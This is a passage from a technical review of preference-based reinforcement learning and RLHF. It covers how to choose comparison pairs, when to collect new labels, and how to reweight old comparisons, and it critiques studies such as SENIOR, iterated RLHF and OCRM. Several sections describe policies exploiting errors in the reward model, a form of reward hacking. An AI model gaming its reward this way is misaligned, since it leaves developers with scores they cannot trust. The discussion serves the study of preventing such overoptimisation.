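A developer can also get new behaviour from a single policy. Zhu and colleagues' method, proximal policy exploration (PPE), looks for behaviour that is close to the policy's own but barely covered by the data. They consider the reward model's errors there especially harmful because those errors directly misguide the next updates.

PPE extends the policy's exploration into nearby regions that the policy has sampled too little, and it selects a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar behaviour for labelling. The unfamiliar pairs widen the range of behaviour that the reward model can evaluate, while the familiar ones help it stay accurate on behaviour it already evaluates well.

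A slightly wider range of actions can help a lot. In the earlier example of a curved reward, 100 noisy scores for actions between 0 and 1 gave an estimate of the curve's bend with a standard error of 1.3. If the policy also tried actions up to 1.5, and 100 scores were spread evenly over the wider range, the standard error would fall to 0.6. The reward model would then be more likely to predict, before the policy passed the peak, that the reward eventually stops rising.

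Zhu and colleagues report that PPE used labels and environment steps more efficiently than their baselines on continuous control tasks. They criticise earlier work for its narrow coverage, but their approach broadly resembles QPA. An earlier version of the paper, *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, says that PPE concentrates on near-policy regions with a policy-aligned query mechanism. PPE therefore widens the range around the current policy, whereas the random draws that Hu and colleagues tested drew on behaviour the policy no longer produced.

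Planning can also direct exploration. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train ensembles of three kinds of model, which predict the reward, the environment's next state and the long-run value. Before each action, a planner imagines many possible sequences of $H$ steps and looks for the one with the highest score:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left( \mu_r + \lambda_r \sigma_r + \lambda_d \sigma_d \right) + \gamma^H \left( \mu_q + \lambda_q \sigma_q \right)$$

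$\mu_r$ and $\mu_q$ are the predicted reward and long-run value. $\sigma_r$, $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_q$ measure uncertainty about the reward, the environment and the value, and the program adjusts their weights during training. The robot takes the first action in the best sequence, then plans again. Planning this way draws the robot towards behaviour that looks good or that the models can't yet predict. Once the label budget runs out, UBP2 switches from the planner to an ordinary learned policy, since nobody will label any further unfamiliar behaviour.

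Nabail and colleagues prove that the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero as training continues. The proof assumes smooth rewards and environments and uses Gaussian processes, which are statistical models with well-understood uncertainty. The method uses neural networks instead, so the guarantee applies to an idealised version of it.

### Choosing varied pairs from the archive

Careful selection can make the archive useful. UBP2 ranks pairs across the whole replay buffer, favouring those with high predicted reward and high uncertainty about that reward. Most methods rank only a random batch of candidates, so they can miss informative pairs outside it. If reward and uncertainty counted equally, a segment with a predicted reward of 25 and an uncertainty of 10 would rank above one with a reward of 30 and an uncertainty of 2. An old segment with low predicted reward and low uncertainty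 would rank near the bottom, which avoids much of the waste in random draws.

The ranking depends on the reward models having accurate uncertainty estimates. If they all give a good but unfamiliar segment a low score with high confidence, the program won't select it. Nabail and colleagues report that, on simulated arm tasks with a scripted teacher, UBP2 needed fewer environment steps on average to learn than methods without a planner. UBP2 differs from those methods in how the robot acts as well as in which pairs the teacher sees, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking.

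SENIOR, the method of Ni and colleagues, selects for distinct motion instead. It first draws random pairs from the replay buffer and measures how tightly the positions of the robot's gripper cluster within each segment. A nearly stationary arm has a dense cluster, and an arm that travels has a sparse one. SENIOR keeps the 30% of pairs with the most motion. It then finds the main axis of movement in each remaining segment and chooses the pairs whose axes are least alike:

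$$d = \mathbf{v}^0 \cdot \mathbf{v}^1$$

Here $\mathbf{v}^0$ and $\mathbf{v}^1$ are unit vectors along the two axes, and a low $d$ means a more distinct pair.

The formula can misjudge how different two movements are. An axis has no forward or backward, so an arm moving left and an arm moving right can have the same $\mathbf{v}$. The sign of the vector is also arbitrary, so two identical movements could get a $d$ of −1 and count as completely different. A developer can fix both problems by using the displacement from the start of the segment to its end, as long as the gripper doesn't return to where it began.

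SENIOR also changes how the policy explores by adding a bonus for gripper positions that are common in the labelled data but rare in the policy's experience. For example, a position that makes up 4% of the labelled data and 1% of recent experience has a ratio of 4, so it earns a larger bonus than one that is equally common in both. The policy then spends more time where the reward model has data, whereas QPA shifts labelling towards the policy's current behaviour. SENIOR's description doesn't clearly exclude segments that labellers rejected from the bonus.

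### How SENIOR performed

The largest improvement over QPA is on SENIOR's six simulated arm tasks. After a million steps, SENIOR averaged 86% success when built on PEBBLE and 97% when built on MRN, against 53% for QPA. On Door Lock, the MRN version reached nearly 100% with 250 labels, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. On a physical arm, SENIOR succeeded in 67 of 80 attempts, compared with 39 for QPA.

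The lead varied greatly between tasks. The PEBBLE version beat QPA by 98% to 26% at closing a window but by only 92% to 90% at locking a door. Ni and colleagues tried three decay rates for SENIOR's exploration bonus and reported the best results, which gives their method some advantage.

When Ni and colleagues removed either the pair selection or the exploration bonus from the MRN version of SENIOR, it still did better than plain MRN, but it learned most efficiently with both. RUNE, an earlier method that explores more generally by adding a bonus for states where the reward models disagree, helped less. It averaged 60%, or 70% when combined with MRN. In the door-lock task, SENIOR's exploration soon concentrated around the lock, but RUNE's didn't.

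Distinct motion may well make pairs easier for people to judge, as Ni and colleagues say, but that can't explain these results, because no pair was difficult for their scripted teacher to label. A more likely explanation is that segments with more movement differ more, so each label carries more information. Comparing segments in which the arm is stationary, for example, gives a reward model very little information about how to open a window.

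Distinct pairs also don't protect against mistakes unrelated to similarity, such as labellers misunderstanding the instructions or pressing the wrong key. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong, SENIOR's pair selection did much worse, and so did QPA.

Another test suggests that QPA wasted some labels on these tasks. When Ni and colleagues discarded queries with low true rewards, QPA's success rate on Handle Press improved. Early in training, many recent segments may have shown an arm that never reached the handle. The same filter lowered the success rate of SENIOR's selection on both tasks they tried, so low-reward segments can still be useful when they contain clear movement.

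### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main tests.

| Test | Task | Teacher | Source of variety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPA with mixed queries | Locomotion | No mistakes | Random pairs from one policy's archive | Worse than recent pairs alone |
| PB² | Locomotion | No mistakes | Recent episodes from three policies | About equal to QPA |
| PB² | Locomotion | Guesses on close pairs | Recent episodes from three policies | Much better than QPA on some tasks |
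| PB² | Plane and maze, 4 to 20 labels | Scripted | Recent episodes from three policies | Higher average at six of eight budgets |
| SENIOR | Simulated arm, 250 or 1,000 labels | No mistakes | Archive pairs with distinct motion, plus new exploration | Much better than QPA on average |

The source of the variety explains much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues sampled at random from an archive of one policy's past behaviour, including its aimless exploration. PB² generated recent alternatives that the reward model scored nearly as high as the anchor. SENIOR used old segments but rejected those in which little happened. The poor result for random archive pairs is therefore little reason to avoid new alternatives or carefully selected old segments.

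Label noise explains why PB² could match QPA in one locomotion experiment and far exceed it in another. An error-free teacher correctly ranks even two nearly identical gaits. When the teacher guesses on close pairs, most of QPA's labels can become unreliable, while gaits from different policies are more likely to differ enough for the teacher to rank them without guessing.

The task matters because not every reward guides a policy gradually. A walker can usually improve by adjusting its current gait, so comparisons between similar gaits remain useful. In a maze, the policy may have to leave an area that the reward model scores highly before it can find a better one. A robot arm may spend whole episodes without touching the object it should move, in which case even a large set of recent pairs contains little information about the task.

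Variety also matters more when there are very few labels, though the evidence for this is weaker. With 100 labels on Walker-walk, there are repeated chances to correct a reward model that starts out wrong, but with four labels there are hardly any. These explanations come from comparing separate studies. A direct test would vary the task, the number of labels and the teacher's mistakes in a single experiment.

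### Which pairs to label

Labelling only recent episodes is a good choice when the labels are accurate and the policy is still improving. It suits locomotion tasks with a reliable scripted teacher, where PB² brought little benefit for its extra compute. Keeping SAC's bonus for unpredictable actions and pairing segments from different episodes can help maintain variety.

If human labellers often declare ties or disagree, the program should keep using recent episodes but choose the pairs more carefully. For example, it could draw 100 candidate pairs from the query buffer and send labellers the eight whose movements differ most, plus two random pairs to catch anything the filter misses. It should measure the difference from the behaviour itself, such as speed, posture or displacement, because predicted rewards repeat the reward model's mistakes. This recipe combines ideas from QPA and SENIOR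 and still needs testing against random recent pairs, with the same amount of labelling time for each.

If the clips are still hard to tell apart after filtering, the policy probably lacks variety. In a fast simulator, the best-supported choice is PB², starting with three policies. On a physical robot, three policies may need too many steps. A modest exploration bonus for a single policy needs fewer, and filtering the archive needs no extra steps.

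With fewer than about 20 labels, it's risky to use them all on the first behaviour the policy settles into. It's safer to label clearly different segments from the exploratory phase first, then move to recent episodes once the policy roughly performs the task. The navigation results support this only weakly, and a few more labels may help more than any rule for selecting segments.

If a policy has stopped improving, an independent judge still finds its behaviour poor, and the recent clips all show the same approach, more comparisons of that approach are unlikely to help. Better options are to train a second policy with a bonus for behaving differently, or to extend exploration slightly beyond the labelled range, as PPE does. Labellers should see some of the new behaviour before the policy trains on it for long, because the reward model's scores are least reliable on that behaviour.

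For arm tasks with long idle stretches, it helps to remove segments with little movement before choosing pairs. Old segments are acceptable here if they show the robot interacting with the object, since they may be the reward model's only examples of that interaction. In tasks that reward keeping still, such as holding a cup level, a motion filter would discard the behaviour that labellers need to see.

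## When to collect new comparisons for a language model

Developers of language models have to decide when to stop training and pay for another round of labels, but not how many recent episodes to draw pairs from, because they usually have no long replay buffer. The near-policy choice is to sample responses from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. Fresh samples are easier to produce than in simulated control because a language model needs only a list of prompts, and two answers to each of 1,000 prompts are a small fraction of what a PPO run generates. Labels are therefore the main cost of a new round.

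### One round, step by step

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the loop and tested its main choices. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample at least two responses to each prompt from the latest checkpoint. The developer chooses the prompts, the checkpoint and how to form pairs.
2. Have people or a stronger model label the pairs. The developer chooses how many labels to buy now and how many to save for later rounds.
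3. Refit the reward model. It can train on the newest comparisons only, on a sample from every round, or on all the comparisons so far.
4. Train the policy on the new scores. It can continue from the latest checkpoint or restart from the model that existed before any RLHF. That model is usually the result of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers.

If two responses from one checkpoint share a flaw, such as an apology at the start of every answer, labels comparing them won't reveal it. Pairing the new response with an earlier checkpoint's answer to the same prompt would expose the change.

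*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to add variety without old checkpoints, which is to pair an ordinary response from the current policy with the best of four responses from the same policy. The best-of-four response is still close to what the policy normally writes, because choosing the best of $n$ responses moves the distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is 0.64 for four. KL divergence is the average logarithm of how much more likely a response is under one policy than under another.

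In the third step, Wolf and colleagues retrain the reward model from the same initial weights every round. They therefore train each new model on all its comparisons equally often, which avoids QPA's bias towards the earliest ones.

### Newest comparisons only, or every round together

Wolf and colleagues compared the options for the third step over four rounds, with 1,000 prompts in each. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward model 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. In every round, the policy restarted from the SFT model and trained for 6,000 PPO steps.

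| Reward model's training data | Comparisons used in round 4 | Result in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest round only | 1,000 | Much better than round 1 |
| Equal samples from every round | 1,000 | Slightly better than newest only |
| All rounds together | 4,000 | Best |

The advantage of using every round was clearest when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from the SFT model. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's policy collapsed to negative gold scores, while the scores of all three versions stayed positive in the fourth round. The paper presents these results as curves, without final scores. The newest-only version had four runs and the others had eight.

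The newest-only result is the clearest evidence here for using fresh responses. Its reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons in round 4, just as the first one did in round 1, so the improvement can't come from a larger training set. However, the developer had paid for 4,000 labels by then. The experiment didn't test collecting all 4,000 on the SFT model's responses at the start, which is the alternative a developer with a fixed budget would consider.

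Using every round probably did best because it provided more data. When Wolf and colleagues kept the training set at 1,000 comparisons, replacing three-quarters of the new ones with older ones did no harm. Old comparisons helped even though some misspecification was likely, since a 70-million-parameter model is unlikely to reproduce a 7-billion-parameter one exactly.

Restarting the policy may explain why. If the policy restarts from the SFT model each round, it repeats its early behaviour, so the reward model must still score that behaviour accurately. A policy that continues from its latest checkpoint may never return to that behaviour. Wolf and colleagues compared the three training sets only with restarts, so their result is weaker evidence for keeping old comparisons when the policy doesn't restart.

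The policy was also unusually free to drift. PPO for language models normally subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here β was 0.0001, so at 200 nats the average penalty was 0.02. A difference of 0.02 between two scores changes a Bradley-Terry preference only from 50% to 50.5%. With a stronger penalty, an old reward model would probably do less damage, so each new round of comparisons would help less.

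Training the reward model on data from all rounds so far takes more compute with each round. If each round adds 1,000 comparisons and the model is trained for one pass over its data per round, four rounds of training cover 10,000 comparisons, against 4,000 when training uses only the newest data. The ratio rises from 2.5 after four rounds to 5.5 after ten. The extra compute is manageable when policy training uses most of the total, as it usually does.

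Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds instead of their data. Averaging the models' scores or weights worked about as well as using the newest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as training on all the data by the fourth round. But both of these methods require running every model, so pooling the comparisons is simpler.

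### Restarting or continuing the policy

In the same experiments, restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable choice, and continuing from the latest policy worked worst. The continued policy exploited errors in the reward model early on and again in the second round, and it never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though a policy that restarted each time improved with the same kind of training data.

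A better reward model can't easily repair a policy after long training. By then the policy's responses are less varied, and PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy still produces. The KL penalty doesn't help either, because it measures only how far the policy has moved since the start of the current round. A policy that moves 50 nats in each round is never penalized for the total distance.

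There is also an intermediate option, which moves the starting point only part of the way towards the trained policy:

$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1 - \eta)\, \pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\, \pi_{k-1}$$

The formula averages the networks' weights. The policy restarts when η = 0 and continues when η = 1. Averaging gave steadily better results over the four rounds and benefited from a larger reward model, but it didn't match restarting and couldn't fix runs that had gone badly wrong.

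Wolf and colleagues credit Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant with the first use of repeated rounds, and report that Anthropic restarted the policy from the SFT model each time. Anthropic used the rounds to try to correct a reward model that had too little data on high-scoring responses. Ye and colleagues also restarted the policy and retrained on all past data in each of their three rounds.

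The drawback is that every round repeats the earlier policy training. When that is too expensive, a developer can continue from a checkpoint saved before the independent judge's scores began to fall, which is less risky than continuing from the end of the previous run.

### How far 1,700 expert ratings can go

A round of collection doesn't need an expert label for every pair. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a small number of expert ratings to train a cheap judge, which then labelled the rest. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, already an old model in 2024, on about 3,000 example conversations. The fine-tuned model wrote four responses to each of up to 16,800 prompts, and GPT, acting as the expert, rated 1,700 of those responses from 0 to 5.

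A second copy of Llama-2, trained on the ratings, acted as a judge. For each remaining prompt, the responses it rated highest and lowest formed a pair, for a total of about 15,000 pairs. The policy then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy improved by more than one percentage point on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, and by one point on MMLU, a knowledge test, with five worked examples in the prompt. Using the expert ratings directly, without a judge, improved it by less than 0.1 points.

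Choosing responses for variety gave slightly larger gains. Chen and colleagues represented each prompt as a list of numbers taken from the policy, then picked a set so that every prompt was close to a selected one. With 1,700 ratings, this raised the gain on five-example MMLU from 1.00 to 1.26 points and on AlpacaEval 2 from 1.18 to 1.33. Results varied between runs by about half a point, so neither difference is reliable.

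They also compared this approach with an off-policy one, in which GPT rated the example conversations instead of the policy's responses:

| Source of the rated responses | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU, five examples | MMLU, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy, varied prompts | +1.33 | +1.26 | +0.54 |
| Example conversations | +0.84 | +0.02 | +0.66 |

Part of the on-policy advantage comes from having more usable ratings. Most of the example answers were good, so their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. After balancing the ratings, Chen and colleagues had only 200 left for training, compared with about 1,500 for the policy's answers.

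A smaller test with 200 training examples for each judge is fairer. When the policy answered a set of hard reasoning questions without writing out its steps, the off-policy judge lowered the policy's score by 5.7 points, while the on-policy judge raised it by 1.3. When the policy wrote out its reasoning, the two judges were about equal.

Old responses did better when the budget was very small and their approximate quality was already known. Training on about 500 ratings of a balanced set of example answers gave better results on AlpacaEval 2 and MMLU than training on about 400 ratings of the policy's own responses. A developer with so few labels may therefore be better off using existing answers that range from bad to good.

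More expert ratings didn't always help. With randomly chosen responses, the AlpacaEval 2 gain was 1.42 points with 1,200 ratings but 0.86 with 4,800. Chen and colleagues suspect overoptimisation, though the difference is small enough to be noise. The study covered only one round, so it doesn't show whether the judge would stay accurate as the policy changed.

### What collecting in rounds guarantees

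A fixed set of comparisons can support a good policy only if it contains enough information about the responses that policy would write. Researchers call this coverage. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, measure how well a policy $\pi$ covers the best policy $\pi^*$ with the coefficient

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

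averaged over prompts. Suppose there are only two possible responses to a prompt, and the best policy gives the better one 80% of the time. If the SFT model gives it 1% of the time, the coefficient is 0.8²/0.01 + 0.2²/0.99 = 64. If a later policy gives it 40% of the time, the coefficient falls to 1.7. Among 2,000 sampled responses, the better one would appear about 20 times in the first case and 800 times in the second.

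Ye and colleagues prove a guarantee for each kind of data. For a fixed dataset of $n$ comparisons, the policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$4b\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

where $b$ grows slowly with the number of preference models under consideration. $C$ measures how much larger a model's error could be on the best policy's responses than on the dataset. If $C$ is 100 times larger, the developer needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. If the dataset contains nothing relevant, $C$ has no upper limit and the guarantee disappears.

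When comparisons are collected in rounds, the initial data doesn't need to cover the best policy. With enough rounds and large enough batches, at least one round produces a policy within any chosen distance of the best. Halving that distance roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed per round. The successful round isn't necessarily the last, so a developer should keep the policy from every round and choose between them with a separate test.

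This guarantee holds only if the set of possible preference models includes the true one and the second response in each pair comes from a policy that explores whatever the existing comparisons leave most uncertain. Sampling twice from the latest checkpoint doesn't meet the second condition. Ye and colleagues' experiment used best-of-four sampling as a practical substitute for such a policy, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

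They argue that fixed datasets probably have very poor coverage in practice. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, a trained policy's responses were on average more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times as likely under that policy as under the initial model. But this figure compares the probabilities of exact texts, while $C$ compares errors in judging them. A reward model that handles paraphrases well can be accurate on a response that no old policy would have written word for word. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the first round's policy didn't collapse until it was about 200 nats away.

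Huang and colleagues give a reason to expect coverage to improve from round to round. They prove that when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a policy's coverage of the best policy improves as its true score, including the penalty, approaches the best possible. Without the penalty, two policies could be almost equally good but share no responses.

The strength of this guarantee depends on how large the penalty is relative to the range of rewards. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 1, a policy 0.1 short of the best has a coefficient of at most 1.9. If rewards range from 0 to 5, the limit for the same shortfall is about 2,200, which guarantees very little. The theory does support keeping old data, because one result shows that a method trained on the comparisons from all rounds together approaches the best policy as the data accumulates.

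In Ye and colleagues' experiment, three rounds raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 4.6% to 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the best policy trained on a fixed set. The comparison somewhat favours the rounds, because picking the best of four responses required extra judgements from the model that supplied the labels.

New responses can also help without new labels. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that reinforcement learning, which generates new responses and scores them with a learned reward, needs weaker data coverage than methods that train only on fixed pairs, provided the reward is bounded. But the reward model's errors remain, and correcting them usually takes new comparisons.

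### Matching the reward model to the policy

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that downloading a reward model with a high benchmark score, instead of collecting comparisons, can fail even when the reward model is closely related to the policy. They trained the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with 17 reward models. The table lists the reward models trained for one pass over correctly labelled data at the same learning rate. Two numbers in a cell come from separate runs.

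| Reward model built on | Comparison data | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9, 71.9 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0, 59.1 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

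The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores but raised the policy's score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, while Tulu-based ones trained on the same data raised it by more than 5. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both trained from the same pretrained model, so sharing that model with the policy wasn't enough to produce the larger gains.

The "best of 16" column makes this result more puzzling. There, the reward model picked the best of 16 responses from the untrained Tulu policy, and the Llama-based models did this better than the others. They could evidently judge the policy's initial responses, so the trouble appeared only when PPO trained the policy to raise their scores. (The two columns use different sets of tasks, so only scores within a column are comparable.)

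Malik and colleagues call the Llama-based reward models "off-policy", although the term normally describes where the labelled responses came from. They also found that reward models slightly favour responses from the model they were built on. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama's style without making its answers better, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

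The study used only one starting policy and three Llama-based reward models. A reverse test, with Llama Instruct as the policy, would show whether a shared model family matters or whether Tulu just makes better reward models for PPO. The match between policy and reward model doesn't have to be exact, since reward models built on a later version of Tulu 3, which had already been through reinforcement learning, also brought the SFT policy to about 60.

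A large and varied dataset can be enough for a first round of training, even if some of the responses come from models other than the policy. The Tulu comparisons cover responses from many models, including the Tulu SFT model. Training on about 270,000 of these comparisons improved the policy by more than 5 points without a new round of labelling.

The prompts mattered too. A reward model trained only on Skywork comparisons did somewhat worse when the policy trained on Tulu prompts, although the Skywork set is also smaller. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own model and prompts. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) also reports that a higher score on reward-model benchmarks doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy.

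### Deciding when to start a new round

The best time to collect new comparisons is shortly before the reward model stops giving useful scores, and that time can't be fixed in advance. If the reward model's ranking accuracy on fresh pairs falls sharply between two saved checkpoints, or an independent judge's scores stop rising, the current comparisons can't improve the policy any further.

Most of the next round's responses should then come from the last good checkpoint, which is closest to the policy the developer wants to improve. A smaller share can come from the end of the run, paired with responses from the good checkpoint, so that labellers see how the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Wolf and colleagues sampled from the previous round's final policy, so this mixture still needs testing.

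It makes sense to save part of the label budget for later rounds. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, most methods gained little after the third round. Three rounds is a reasonable first plan, but not a rule, because their models were tiny by current standards. The developer can stop buying labels if a new round doesn't raise the independent judge's score by more than the normal variation between runs.

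A developer should collect new comparisons when the prompts change or when switching to a different base model, even if the policy has barely changed. The prompts change, for example, when a model trained for general chat starts answering medical questions. After a switch of base model, the developer should first train a new reward model on the existing comparisons, starting from a model in the new base model's family, and test it on a few hundred of the new policy's responses. If the reward model ranks them well, the first full round of labels can wait until the policy has begun to change.

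## How to reuse old comparisons when no new labels can be had

A project may run out of money for labelling while its policy is still training. The developer then has the old comparisons, the model that wrote their responses, and as many new unlabelled responses as the compute budget allows. Ackermann and colleagues proposed off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM) for this situation, which refits the reward model on the old comparisons using importance weights. Three other methods train the reward model on signals from the policy's new responses, without anyone judging those responses.

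### Weighting a comparison

Suppose the old policy $\pi^1$ wrote both responses to a prompt $x$, and the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. The probability of that comparison appearing in the data is a product of four things: the probability of the prompt, the probability of each response under $\pi^1$, and the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$. For the current policy $\pi^i$, only the two response probabilities change. Dividing one product by the other leaves

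$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y_w \mid x)\;\pi^i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w \mid x)\;\pi^1(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the current policy is four times as likely as the old one to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 2 and the comparison's loss counts double. With these weights, the expected loss on old comparisons equals the expected loss on the current policy's comparisons, so the refitted model approaches the best fit to current behaviour as old data accumulates. An unweighted fit generally doesn't. The weights correct only for changes in the responses. If the prompts or the labellers' standards have changed too, the terms for them no longer cancel out of the weight.

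The straight-line example shows how much weighting can help and when it fails. The old actions lie between 0 and 1, and the line fitted to them has a slope of +3. Suppose the policy has moved to actions between 0.5 and 1.5, where the best slope is +2. Weighting ignores the old actions below 0.5 and fits the line to those between 0.5 and 1. The slope is then +2.5, which removes half of the error. Once the policy's actions lie between 2.5 and 3.5, every old action has a weight of zero and there is nothing to fit. With a language model, the weights on old comparisons never reach zero, but they can all come close to it.

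The developer also needs the old policy's probability for every labelled response. If the comparisons came from a dozen models, the developer has to keep all of those models. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), a variant of DPO, avoids this requirement by using only the current policy's probability as the weight. Ackermann and colleagues show that this adjustment is correct only if the old policy was equally likely to write every response, though WPO still beat DPO in some of their experiments.

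Segments from a simulated robot are harder to weight. The simulator's transition probabilities cancel, and the actions contribute a product of ratios as before. But the weight also includes the ratio of how often each policy reaches the segment's first state, and the policies' action probabilities alone don't determine that ratio.

### How large the weights get

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences per token compound. If the current policy's log-probability is higher than the old policy's by 0.05 per token, a comparison of two 50-token responses gets a weight of $e^{0.05 \times 100} = e^5 \approx 148$. If it is lower by the same amount, the weight is about 1/148. The first comparison then counts about 22,000 times as much as the second.

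A few comparisons with large weights $w$ can dominate the fit. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, estimates how many equally weighted comparisons would give the same precision. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the effective sample size is $e^{-9}$ times the actual number of comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues generated 278,496 labelled pairs for each experiment, which would then have an effective sample size of about 34.

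Their error bound has the same problem. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no single loss exceeds $C$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the refitted model's loss on current comparisons exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C \sqrt{\frac{2}{N} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}}$$

$N$ is the number of comparisons, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the reward model could fit random labels, which gets harder as $N$ grows. The largest weight, $W$, multiplies both terms. With scores between −1 and 1, $C$ is 2.13. For 278,496 pairs and 95% confidence, the second term is then 0.011 when $W = 1$. When $W = 148$ it is 1.6, more than twice the loss from guessing at random (0.69), so the bound is useless. Bringing the term back down to 0.011 would take about 22,000 times as many comparisons. The real $W$ is probably even larger, since it has to cover every pair that could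 occur.

Ackermann and colleagues controlled the weights in two ways at once. Flattening raises each weight to a small power $\eta$, which they set to 0.001. Relative weighting replaces the old policy in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% current, so that no weight can exceed 10. Their appendix combines the two by applying the power to the relative weight:

| Log-ratio for the pair | Raw weight | Relative only | Flattened only | Both |
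|---|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | about 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0075 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +5 | 148 | 9.4 | 1.005 | 1.002 |
| +200 | about 10⁸⁷ | 10 | 1.22 | 1.002 |

With both adjustments, a comparison's weight can rise by at most 0.23%. It can fall further, but even a comparison with a log-ratio of −200 keeps 82% of its weight. Dividing all the weights by their average wouldn't restore the differences, because it leaves their ratios unchanged. In the language-model experiments, the "corrected" reward model therefore trained on nearly the same objective as the original one. The error bound doesn't apply to the "corrected" model either, because the flattened weights no longer convert the old loss into the current one.

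The paper describes $\eta = 0.001$ as roughly a geometric mean over the tokens of a 106-token response, but that would require $\eta = 1/106 \approx 0.009$, about nine times larger. Even that value would reduce the weight of 148 to about 1.05.

Relative weights without flattening would have tested the idea more seriously. Developers can also discard extreme examples. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025) describes how verl, a library for training language models, does this by combining importance weights with rejection sampling.

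### OCRM's results

OCRM trains the policy in stages. Each stage after the first begins by refitting the reward model on the old comparisons, weighted for the current policy. It then resets the critic and trains the policy for another 100,000 samples. The KL penalty in these stages measures distance from the policy at the start of the stage instead of from the SFT model.

The table shows the percentage of responses that the gold reward model preferred to a reference answer. The summarisation result for Pythia 1B is an average over three seeds, and the others come from single runs. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy was trained with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt with one another instead of training a critic.

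| Task | Policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summarisation | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summarisation | Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summarisation | Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

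OCRM as a whole improves on PPO for Pythia 1B on summarisation, where the gain is 10.7 points with a 95% margin of error of roughly 5.5. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is weaker evidence, because PPO did unusually badly with that model and fell well below DPO. On the chatbot task, the gains are only 3 to 4 points, from one run each.

OCRM also helped when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge. PPO scored 57.0% and three stages of OCRM scored 70.4%. In another single run on summarisation, a fourth stage raised the score from 71.7% to 74.4% and a fifth raised it to 74.9%, so the score seems to level off around there.

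Refitting adds modestly to training time. Each refit took 52 minutes on eight A100 graphics cards, including ten minutes to compute the weights, and three stages took 653 minutes in total, compared with 549 for PPO. The policy's answers were also slightly less varied. On average, 20 chatbot answers to the same prompt fell into 11.3 groups by meaning, compared with 11.9 for PPO.

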